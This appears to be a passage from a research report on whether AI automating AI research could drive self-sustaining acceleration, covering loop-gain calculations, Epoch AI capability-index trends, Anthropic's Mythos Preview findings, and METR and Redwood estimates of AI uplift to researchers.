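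We can check the formula against the loop world in the first section, where each technology grew at *g*/2 on its own and at *g* with the other's help. Each link passes on half of any change in growth, so the loop gain is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If we cut the link from software to hardware, hardware grows at *g*/2. Software still gets half of that, so it grows at *g*/2 + *g*/4 = 0.75*g*, which is a quarter less than before, as the formula predicts. The formula also explains why a drop of 3 percentage points in hardware's own progress reduced its growth by 4 points in that world, since 3/(1 − 0.25) = 4.

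Cutting the same link reduces hardware's growth by half, not a quarter. Hardware loses both the feedback from its own progress through software and the help from software's independent progress. How much the loop adds is therefore a narrower question than how much the other technology helps.

### A rough calculation for AI

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the terms in the condition. When growth is steady, the return to research, λ/β, equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They take the 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort has tripled each year too, because staff at leading AI companies and the world's stock of AI chips have grown roughly that fast. The return to research is then ln 3/ln 3 = 1.

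They measure capability with Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Comparing models' scores with their training compute gives a slope of about 6.5, so doubling the compute raises the score by about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, although the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found cast doubt on this.

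The remaining quantity is *u*, the increase in research productivity from each extra ECI point. The loop gain is 1 × *u* × 6.5, so it exceeds 1 if *u* is more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. An improvement of 15 per cent per point, compounded over 4.5 points, doubles research productivity. With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency also doubles research effort.

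Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Claude Opus 4.7. By this standard, Anthropic, which makes both, would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive. Nobody has published such a measurement, so Cunningham and colleagues look at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Estimates at the time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. Over 16 points, that is (ln 4)/16, or about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold.

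A loop this strong would still matter a great deal. The 9 per cent implies a loop gain of about 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6. If that gain stayed constant, the loop would eventually account for more than half of algorithmic progress and more than double its logarithmic rate.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency would triple each year without the loop, and a trip round the loop takes a year. With the unrounded gain of 0.56, the yearly improvement would rise from 3-fold to 5.6-fold, then 7.9-fold and 9.6-fold, and eventually level off at about 12-fold. Each increase in the logarithmic growth rate would be only 56 per cent as large as the last, but someone who watched only the first few years might expect growth to keep speeding up. With a gain above 1, each increase would be larger than the last.

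There are good reasons to doubt that the gain is this high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, because staff reported it themselves. The figure also concerns work that people do with AI, but research effort includes experimental compute too, so doubling what staff can do less than doubles total research effort. And the survey comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model's score.

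The loop may also be too new to have had its full effect. Coding agents came into wide use only recently, and researchers estimated the threefold rate from models released before then.

The 0.56 doesn't cover everything that AI contributes to research either. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would make AI systems better research assistants even if algorithms didn't improve. This help comes from outside the loop, as does the help that hardware gets from software's independent progress in the loop world.

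### How firm is the 15 per cent?

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimates behind it. The table below uses other published rates of algorithmic progress, with research effort still tripling each year. The lowest is the rate for small training runs that Cunningham and colleagues take from Gundlach's work, and the highest is Ho's best guess for all training.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point | Loop gain if the actual figure is 9% |
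|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

At tenfold growth a year, the same survey answer puts AI above the threshold instead of below it. But research effort may also have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort had also grown tenfold a year, the return to research would be back at 1.

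The 9 per cent is also an average over 16 points, while the condition depends on how much the next point adds. Cunningham and colleagues expect the amount added per point to be rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold uplift came in the last four points, those points would have added about 17 per cent each, enough to pass the threshold. The calculation shows which quantities matter, but it is weak evidence that AI is currently below the threshold.

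### Loops across several technologies

Hardware and software progress may accelerate together even if each would slow down on its own. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for when this happens with any number of connected technologies. The table below shows the information the condition requires, using invented values.

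| A 1 per cent improvement in | Raises yearly additions to hardware by | Raises yearly additions to software by |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Software | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Hardware's effect on itself is 0.8, which is 0.2 short of the dividing line of 1. Software's is 0.7, which is 0.3 short, so neither would accelerate alone. But if hardware becomes 1 per cent better, software eventually becomes 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 per cent better, which makes hardware a further 1.33 × 0.2/0.2 = 1.33 per cent better. This is more than the initial 1 per cent, so the two accelerate together. If software helped hardware only half as much, the further improvement would be 0.67 per cent and they would not accelerate.

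With more technologies, there are too many loops to follow one at a time, so mathematicians treat the table as a matrix and calculate its *dominant eigenvalue*. In the example, this is 1.04, which means that if hardware improves by 1 per cent and software by 1.19 per cent, the yearly additions to each rise by 1.04 times those percentages. Acceleration sustains itself if the eigenvalue is above 1, because improvements in that proportion then raise the yearly additions by a larger percentage than the levels. The eigenvalue of 1.04 and the loop gain of 1.33 are different measures, but for this pair of technologies they cross 1 at the same point.

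The condition can also include an economic loop, in which better AI systems bring in revenue that pays for training compute. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of this loop to the loop gain from research. If the research gain is 0.56, economic loops would have to supply the other 0.44 to reach a total of 1. The training compute loop alone would supply that much if each ECI point raised the money available for training compute by about 7 per cent, assuming that investment in compute grows in proportion to income. They found no good measurement of how much each point raises that money.

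In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth then becomes mathematically infinite within six years. Since so little of the other work is automated, the result shows how much several weak loops can add to a strong one. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, so the six years are not a forecast that starts from today.

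Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own: about 50 per cent for the software loop, 65 per cent for the loop through better chip technology and 80 per cent for the loop through making more chips. These are judgements based on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who are also among Davidson's co-authors, so the estimates do not independently confirm the model.

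The chip loops may be stronger, but they are slower because factories take years to build. In these models, a delay slows a loop's effects but doesn't change whether its gain exceeds 1. If each trip around the loop multiplied the growth rate by 1.2, the growth rate would double in about a year with three-month trips and in nearly eight years with two-year trips.

### The dispute over diminishing returns

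Researchers who expect AI to accelerate itself mostly argue about what happens after full automation. At that point, if algorithms need half as much computing to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Research effort then rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, so *u* × *v* equals 1 and the loop gain equals the return to research. The debate is then about whether that return is above 1.

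In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. They estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between the eight months that Ho and colleagues found for training efficiency to double and the roughly four months it takes for the cost of running a model to halve, which is partly due to cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

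In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of the return, whose central values for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If the return stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty is substantial and the data limited.

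The difference between a return of 1.2 and the value of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use is well within the margin of error, although 1.2 implies acceleration and 1 implies only steady growth. Estimates of the return depend heavily on what counts as research effort. A study that counts only researchers attributes to them progress that growing experimental compute helped to produce, so its estimate is too high for a world in which the number of researchers grows but compute does not. Learning curves similarly attribute to experience progress that came from other sources.

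The historical return may also not apply to a sudden, very large increase in effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the conventional model predicts an explosion if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. Those inputs grew gradually, so the historical figures reflect research communities that had time to absorb new people. Automation could multiply the workforce far more quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, one leading company's present computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Many of them might repeat each other's experiments or have to wait for each other's results. In the model, this would lower λ and therefore the return to research.

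Some direct evidence of diminishing returns comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, for a given amount of money. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first but more or less stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one well-studied problem, and later systems may do better. Still, it shows how an agent could look impressive on a small budget but add little when a company runs thousands of copies.

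AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training needs two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. The loop gain could start above 1 and then fall sharply, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the range of automated tasks expands fast enough. But Chan and colleagues note that there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

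### What fixed compute does to the gain

Whether experimental compute limits research is still unsettled, but it is easy to calculate how it could affect the loop gain. Suppose the return to research is 1.5, and automated researchers account for half of research effort and experimental compute for the other half. If compute stays fixed, doubling the number of automated researchers raises effort by a factor of √2, or 41 per cent. The loop gain is then 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is too low for full automation to lead to self-sustaining acceleration.

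The gain would exceed 1 only if the researchers' share were above 83 per cent with a return of 1.2, or above 53 per cent with a return of 1.9. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. That would be too little in either case, though the share could change a lot once AI systems do the research. If each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, the gain falls towards zero as researchers run out of chips for their experiments.

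Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments each year. They argue similarly that better algorithms could shorten training runs, which can take three months or more and would otherwise limit how quickly one generation of AI could follow another. The argument about experiments holds if researchers can keep learning from experiments that reach a fixed level of performance. It fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest AI models, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, because developers tend to use efficiency gains to build more capable AI, and each experiment then needs as much compute as before. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether useful experiments have to be that large.

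Even if the gain exceeds 1, only some capabilities may accelerate. The loop needs only those that help with AI research, such as writing and optimising code. Cunningham and colleagues think these could accelerate first because a computer can check the results quickly. Skills that depend on scarce data or slow tests in the physical world, as in much of biology, might improve no faster than before. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate without a similar change in economic output.

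## Finding the cause of a measured acceleration

A self-sustaining feedback loop would make a chart of AI capability bend upwards, but so would a sudden rise in spending, a new training method or a change in the tests. Before we attribute the bend to a loop, we have to check that progress really sped up and then work out why.

### The bend of 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. If doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, even a steady rise in the score corresponds to exponential growth in compute. A gain of 8 points a year is equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.4 each year, and a gain of 15 points to multiplying it by ten. Epoch AI also points to METR's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can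 complete with a 50 per cent chance of success. The time horizon began growing 40 per cent faster in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for a bend more carefully, using four measures and eight candidate curves. The simplest curve is a straight line. Another is a line that may bend once, and a third is a pair of lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest. The other five steepen smoothly, ranging from a curve that bends only slightly to one that becomes infinite at a finite date.

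A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better than a rigid one, so the researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error over the next six months, then added another observation and repeated. They also checked whether dropping a single observation would change which curve predicted best.

| Measure | Predictions start from | Evidence of acceleration |
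|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Strong |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Strong |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Strong |
| Index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark | January 2025 | None |

Across the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several of the steepening curves predicted about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

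WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not trained their models for these conditions, which may be why progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did show an acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

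The ECI has not kept accelerating since. In a later update, Epoch AI describes the leading score as rising in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about halfway through that period. Measured between end points, the best score rose by about 15 points a year both in the eleven months before GPT-5 and in the ten months after it. A feedback loop with a gain above 1 should have made the second rate higher than the first.

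### Bends that come from the measuring

The measured size of an acceleration depends on where the record begins. The table below shows how fast the leading score rose from each of three possible starting points to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, calculated from Epoch AI's scores.

| Starting model | Date | Points a year to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GLaM | December 2021 | 7.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 4.2 |
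| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.4 |

The leading score rose by about 17 points a year from April 2024 to November 2025. That is twice the earlier rate if the earlier period starts with GLaM, and twelve times if it starts with GPT-4, because the leading score hardly moved in the year after GPT-4. Starting with GLaM gives a longer but less reliable record, because GLaM's score could be anywhere from 89 to 116 and Epoch AI urges caution with all scores from before 2023.

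The scale can create or remove a bend too. Here are the results of an imaginary benchmark on three scales.

| Year | Correct answers | Odds of a correct answer | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 73% | 2.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 88% | 7.4 | 2 |
| 4 | 95% | 20.1 | 3 |

Progress slows in the first column of results, speeds up in the second and stays steady in the third. The ECI works roughly like the third. Its underlying method predicts a model's score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns log odds into a percentage. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, which fitted the scores about equally well, so the data don't show which scale is right. Stretching a scale evenly doesn't affect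 the comparison, because it changes the number of points per year but not the ratio between two rates.

A third problem is that people write new benchmarks to challenge the newest models. Models might, for example, gain 5 points a year in general knowledge and 15 in programming. If the early tests cover knowledge and the later ones cover programming, an index that joins the tests will rise by 5 points a year and then by 15, even though neither skill is improving any faster.

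Something like this may have affected the ECI. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used date from 2024 or later, and the first of these appeared in April 2024, the month of the measured break. Many of the newer ones test programming, mathematics or computer use. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random, the average yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units on their scale, compared with 0.55 for the full set, so no small group of tests produces the overall trend. But most of the newer tests could still share a bias, and the check concerns the average rate of improvement rather than the change in that rate.

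They also looked for signs that companies train their models for particular tests. Models seemed slightly more capable on benchmarks that AI companies report results on than on others of similar age. The difference was equivalent to two or three months of progress and could be due to chance.

WeirdML is the only measure that shows no acceleration. It is a single benchmark, so this is what we would expect if a changing mix of benchmarks caused the acceleration in the others. Epoch AI's two explanations fit that result equally well. Running a fixed set of tests on models from before and after 2024 would help identify the cause, as long as the tests were hard enough. If the best models all scored close to 100 per cent, the results could not show a real acceleration.

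### How quickly a bend shows

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to measure how soon their method could detect an acceleration. The simulated models improved steadily until a known date and faster after it, and each was tested on a random quarter of the available benchmarks. The researchers estimated capabilities from the scores and fitted a line with one bend to the leading models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was steep enough compared with the slope before it.

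With moderate noise, the method could detect a doubling of the rate within two to three months. Raising the noise from half that level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. But the method also reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none, and in up to 54 per cent under the worst conditions.

If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method detected every one, it would flag 10 real accelerations and about 34 false ones in every 100 periods, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using it only to decide what to examine more closely.

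On the real data, the method found a break in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times the earlier one, just below the threshold of 2. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 moved the break to mid-2024 and reduced the ratio to about 1.7. The evidence for some acceleration in 2024 is fairly good, since several measures agree and the conclusion held across Epoch AI's different ways of preparing the data. The size and date of the acceleration are much less certain.

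### What else changed

Several things that could speed up AI progress changed in 2024 and 2025, and their effects should have shown up at different times and in different places.

| Possible cause | When it should show | Where it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models and reinforcement learning | From September 2024, as each company adopts them | Reasoning models ahead of others, mainly on tasks a computer can check |
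| More computation for each answer | At once | The same model scores higher when it may compute for longer |
| Faster growth in training spending | Months later, when the larger models come out | Most kinds of task, with little gain among models of equal compute |
| Faster growth in research staff | Gradually | Most kinds of task, including among models of equal compute |
| AI coding tools | After researchers start to use them | Companies that use the tools most, increasingly as the tools improve |

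Spending and staff could have caused the acceleration only if their own growth rates increased. Training compute that grows fourfold every year, for example, raises capability at a steady rate.

AI doing AI research probably didn't cause the 2024 acceleration, because AI coding tools came too late to have started it. Claude Code came out ten months after the measured break in the ECI and five months after the first reasoning models, and even then it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all.

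Reasoning models fit the pattern best, because they explain why the separate lines predicted so well and why the clearest gains came in programming and mathematics. DeepSeek's models allow an unusually close comparison, because the company made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base model that underlies DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1, which came out less than a month later, at 139.7. Non-reasoning models had been gaining 6 points a year, so the 6.6-point difference equals about a year of progress at that rate.

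This comparison can't separate the effect of the new training from that of the extra computation R1 uses for each answer. Epoch AI acknowledges the same difficulty in the wider record, since developers increased reinforcement learning, computation per answer and written-out reasoning within a few months of each other. OpenAI's Pro models, which use more computation per answer, give a rough idea of that factor's effect. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points more than GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points more than GPT-5.5. Several of these Pro models set records, so part of the recent rise in the leading score comes from using more computation per answer.

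The timing is a problem for this explanation, because April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning models. The fitting method could be responsible, since a line that can bend but not jump has to start climbing early to reach scores that jumped in September. However, non-reasoning models also seem to have started improving faster. Their best score rose by 1.3 points a year between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and then by about 11 points a year up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. If this change is real, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. The change may not be real, because GPT-4's true score could be as low as 121, which would make the earlier rate about 6 points a year.

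### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026, timing no longer ruled out an effect from AI tools. In the system card describing its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, published that April, Anthropic reported another acceleration. The company had built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fitted two straight lines to the scores of its own leading models and divided the later slope by the earlier one, repeating this with the lines meeting at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the lines met.

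The range is so wide because one model has a large effect on the slope of a short line. If an index has been rising by 15 points a year and the newest model lands 6 points above the trend, the rate is about 29 points a year when measured from a model released five months earlier, roughly double the previous rate. It is 51 points a year when measured from a model released two months earlier, more than triple the previous rate. The ratio of 4.3 therefore does not mean that Anthropic had evidence of a stronger acceleration than the ratio of 1.86 would indicate.

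Anthropic says the ratio was fairly stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or models. But few of its benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview, so the model's score has a large margin of error and could rise or fall with a different reasonable choice of benchmarks.

The jump also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd puts it at about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. But he also reports an outside estimate of about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, which is close to the industry's existing trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released later the same month, scored 161.7. Todd adds that 161 may be slightly too high, because Anthropic apparently gave a score of 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June original, and Epoch AI rates the October version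 4.3 points above the June one.

These results are consistent with each other. The outside estimate is converted from Anthropic's own scores, so it isn't an independent test of the model. It does show that a company can speed up relative to its own past while the industry's leading score stays on trend, particularly if the company had been a little behind. The error in the scale affects the comparison with other companies but would not by itself change the ratio between Anthropic's two slopes.

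### What the interviews can establish

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research, and concluded that the measured acceleration did not come from AI speeding up its research. Its most direct evidence is interviews with the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time.

Interviews are a reasonable way to learn where an idea came from, because the researchers know who proposed it, what they tried first and whether a model suggested the decisive step. Interviews are less useful for estimating how long the work would have taken without AI. Saving an hour on each of a thousand experiments could bring an advance forward by weeks without anybody remembering a significant contribution. People's first impressions of AI's role can also be wrong. Staff initially credited Mythos Preview with several major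 research contributions. Anthropic followed up and found that these were real, but smaller than or different from what staff had thought. Anthropic did not look as hard for contributions that staff had overlooked.

Anthropic also doesn't say how much of the jump is explained by the gains it identified. Suppose a model scores 8 points more than one released two months earlier, when the old trend would have added 2.5, and the company can trace 4 of the 5.5 extra points to particular human ideas. The remaining 1.5 points over two months amount to 9 points a year, or 60 per cent of the old rate, and AI tools might account for anywhere from none to all of that.

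Anthropic also had a stake in the answer. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which automated research doubles the pace of progress, so an AI explanation could have meant that the threshold had been reached. Anthropic admits that the interviews are the evidence it can least support in public, because the details of the advance are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information, but the outside tests it describes cover what the model can do, not where the gains came from. In the company's favour, it published the bend and was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

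Anthropic's other arguments don't depend on anyone's memory. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier, weaker models, so it can't show what Mythos Preview contributes to its successors. Anthropic also estimated that the fourfold uplift its staff reported would make progress less than twice as fast.

Todd reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He considers four explanations: a fluke or some catching up, an unusually large training run, general skills at long tasks that will keep improving, and a feedback loop through more productive researchers. He finds the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. On the estimate that each doubling of training compute adds 4.5 points, 2.5 times the usual compute would put a model 6 points above trend. Price is only a rough guide to model size,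 and size is only a rough guide to training compute, but a large training run could explain the acceleration without a new human idea or any help from AI.

Anthropic uses the slope mainly to rule out an AI effect. It reasons that if the trend hasn't steepened, AI isn't speeding up progress. This inference can fail because AI tools could be making up for slower growth in compute or staff, just as rising material prices can hide a factory's savings from learning.

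### Whether the jump lasted

The explanations predict different results for the next models. If the acceleration came from a fluke or a single very large training run, progress should fall back towards the old trend. If it came from a feedback loop, or from skills that keep building on each other, the next models should also be above that trend.

Anthropic (2026) concluded in its May system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's published scores don't include Mythos Preview, but they cover the Anthropic models around it.

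| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 | 153.3 to 156.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | 154.1 to 157.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | 155.6 to 159.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

The Opus models gained at a rate of 9 points a year between February and May, and 25 points a year between May and July. An observer could have reported a slowdown in the first period and an acceleration in the second. From February to July, the rate was 14 points a year, the same as the industry's trend.

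Fable 5 scored only 1 or 2 points more than the outside estimate for Mythos Preview two months earlier. If the pace had doubled to 28 points a year from April onwards, the best score would have reached about 169 by late July, but no model released by then scored above 162.5. The jump therefore seems to have been a single step, as we would expect from a large training run or a company catching up.

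The evidence against a feedback loop is weaker than it looks. Companies can withhold their strongest models, and the models released by July may have been too far along in development to benefit much from Mythos Preview. The scores are also imprecise: Fable 5's interval is more than 6 points wide, equivalent to over five months of progress at the usual rate. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the ECI switched in November 2026 to a Bayesian statistical model that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. This should make it easier to judge whether a single new model is really above the trend.

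## Measuring how much AI contributes to AI research

AI can speed up AI progress only through a chain of effects. It makes some research tasks faster, which makes researchers more productive, which speeds up a laboratory's research, which brings better models sooner. Most measurements cover the first one or two effects. The question of feedback concerns the last effect, *AI-attributable acceleration*. This is the part of a speed-up in AI progress that would not have occurred without AI doing research work.

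### From a faster task to faster progress

Suppose coding takes a third of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast. In a 12-hour job, coding then takes 1 hour instead of 4, so the whole job takes 9 hours. The researcher works 12/9 = 1.33 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 8 hours would limit the speedup to 1.5 times.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, offers a rough formula for this link in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

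speed of algorithmic research = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, staff who work 1.33 times as fast make algorithmic research go 1.17 times as fast. Redwood guesses that about two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and the rest from larger training runs. If AI help affects only the algorithms, overall progress is 2/3 × 1.17 + 1/3 ≈ 1.11 times as fast.

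| Link | Speed-up | Why it is smaller than the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 | |
| The researcher's whole job | 1.33 | Reading, planning and meetings take as long as before |
| The laboratory's algorithmic research | 1.17 | Experiments have no more compute |
| Overall progress | 1.11 | Training runs grow no faster |

The exponents are guesses. Redwood considers any staff exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the choice matters more when the uplift is large. If AI made staff four times faster at everything, progress would be 1.3 times faster with an exponent of 0.3 and 2.1 times faster with 0.7.

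AI agents doing research can spend most of their time waiting. During four days of post-training experiments, the agents in *Athanor* (2026) spent 87 per cent of the time waiting for jobs to finish and 3.6 per cent reasoning, so reasoning twice as fast would have saved less than 2 per cent of the total time. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), queues and training took up about 90 per cent of a ten-week project.

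Waiting matters less when experiments are small. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, a run takes under two minutes. One leading contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

An agent can also make up for a shortage of compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks. The tested model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second agent, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the experts, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. In a laboratory, that would be like running every experiment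 on chips 2.3 times as fast.

The tasks were small, with quick feedback and clear scores, so the advantage may not carry over to experiments that take weeks. The trend also depends on the measure. Models' efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

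### Trials with and without AI

The most direct way to measure the first link is to randomise access to AI. METR did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). According to Fortune, the 16 developers had expected AI to make them faster.

METR (2026) reported in February on a follow-up that began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each. Among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Among the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have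 had no effect in either group.

METR considers the follow-up unreliable, mainly because it missed some developers and tasks. Some developers would not join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had banned AI.

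A trial can miss a large effect if developers keep some tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI. AI makes three of them four times faster and doesn't help with the other seven, so the total falls from 100 hours to 77.5, a speed-up of 1.29. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the trial will show no effect.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. The bias is likely to get worse as AI improves, because more people will refuse to work without it. Agents also make time harder to measure, since a developer can start an agent on one task and do something else while it runs.

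### What workers report

Surveys don't require banning AI, but respondents have to guess how they would have worked without it. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. It asked separately about speed and value, because AI can make people much faster at work that isn't worth much. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but hardly matters to the project. The median estimate was that AI made respondents 3 times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question about value.

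Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's trial was finding a slowdown in a different group at about that time. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who like AI may have been more likely to reply. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It was able to check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the earlier overestimates, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious.

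The fourfold uplift in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview comes from a much less detailed Slack poll of 130 employees. Redwood points out that "four times more productive" could mean at least three things. AI might help as much as everyone working four times as fast. It might help as much as having four times as many colleagues, which is worth less because people on large teams duplicate work and wait for each other. Or this week's tasks might have taken four times as long without AI, which is worth even less if people would have skipped some of them.

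Redwood's formula uses the first of these, and Redwood's best guess for it is 1.55 times, not four. This would make overall progress about 1.2 times faster. Todd reaches the same 1.2 from an estimate of 1.6.

Anthropic and Redwood also disagree about how uplift translates into faster progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, or about fortyfold. Under Redwood's formula, a 5.3-fold uplift would be enough. If Anthropic's conversion is correct, even huge reported productivity gains have little effect on progress. Redwood suspects that the poll mostly captured general impressions, in which case neither conversion applies to its answers.

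### Counting the work that AI does

Companies can measure how much AI does more easily than how much it adds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. That share doesn't show how much Claude increased output. If the same people would have written all the code themselves in the same time, Claude added nothing to output, even though it wrote 80 per cent of the code. If they would have written only the other 20 per cent, it multiplied their output by five.

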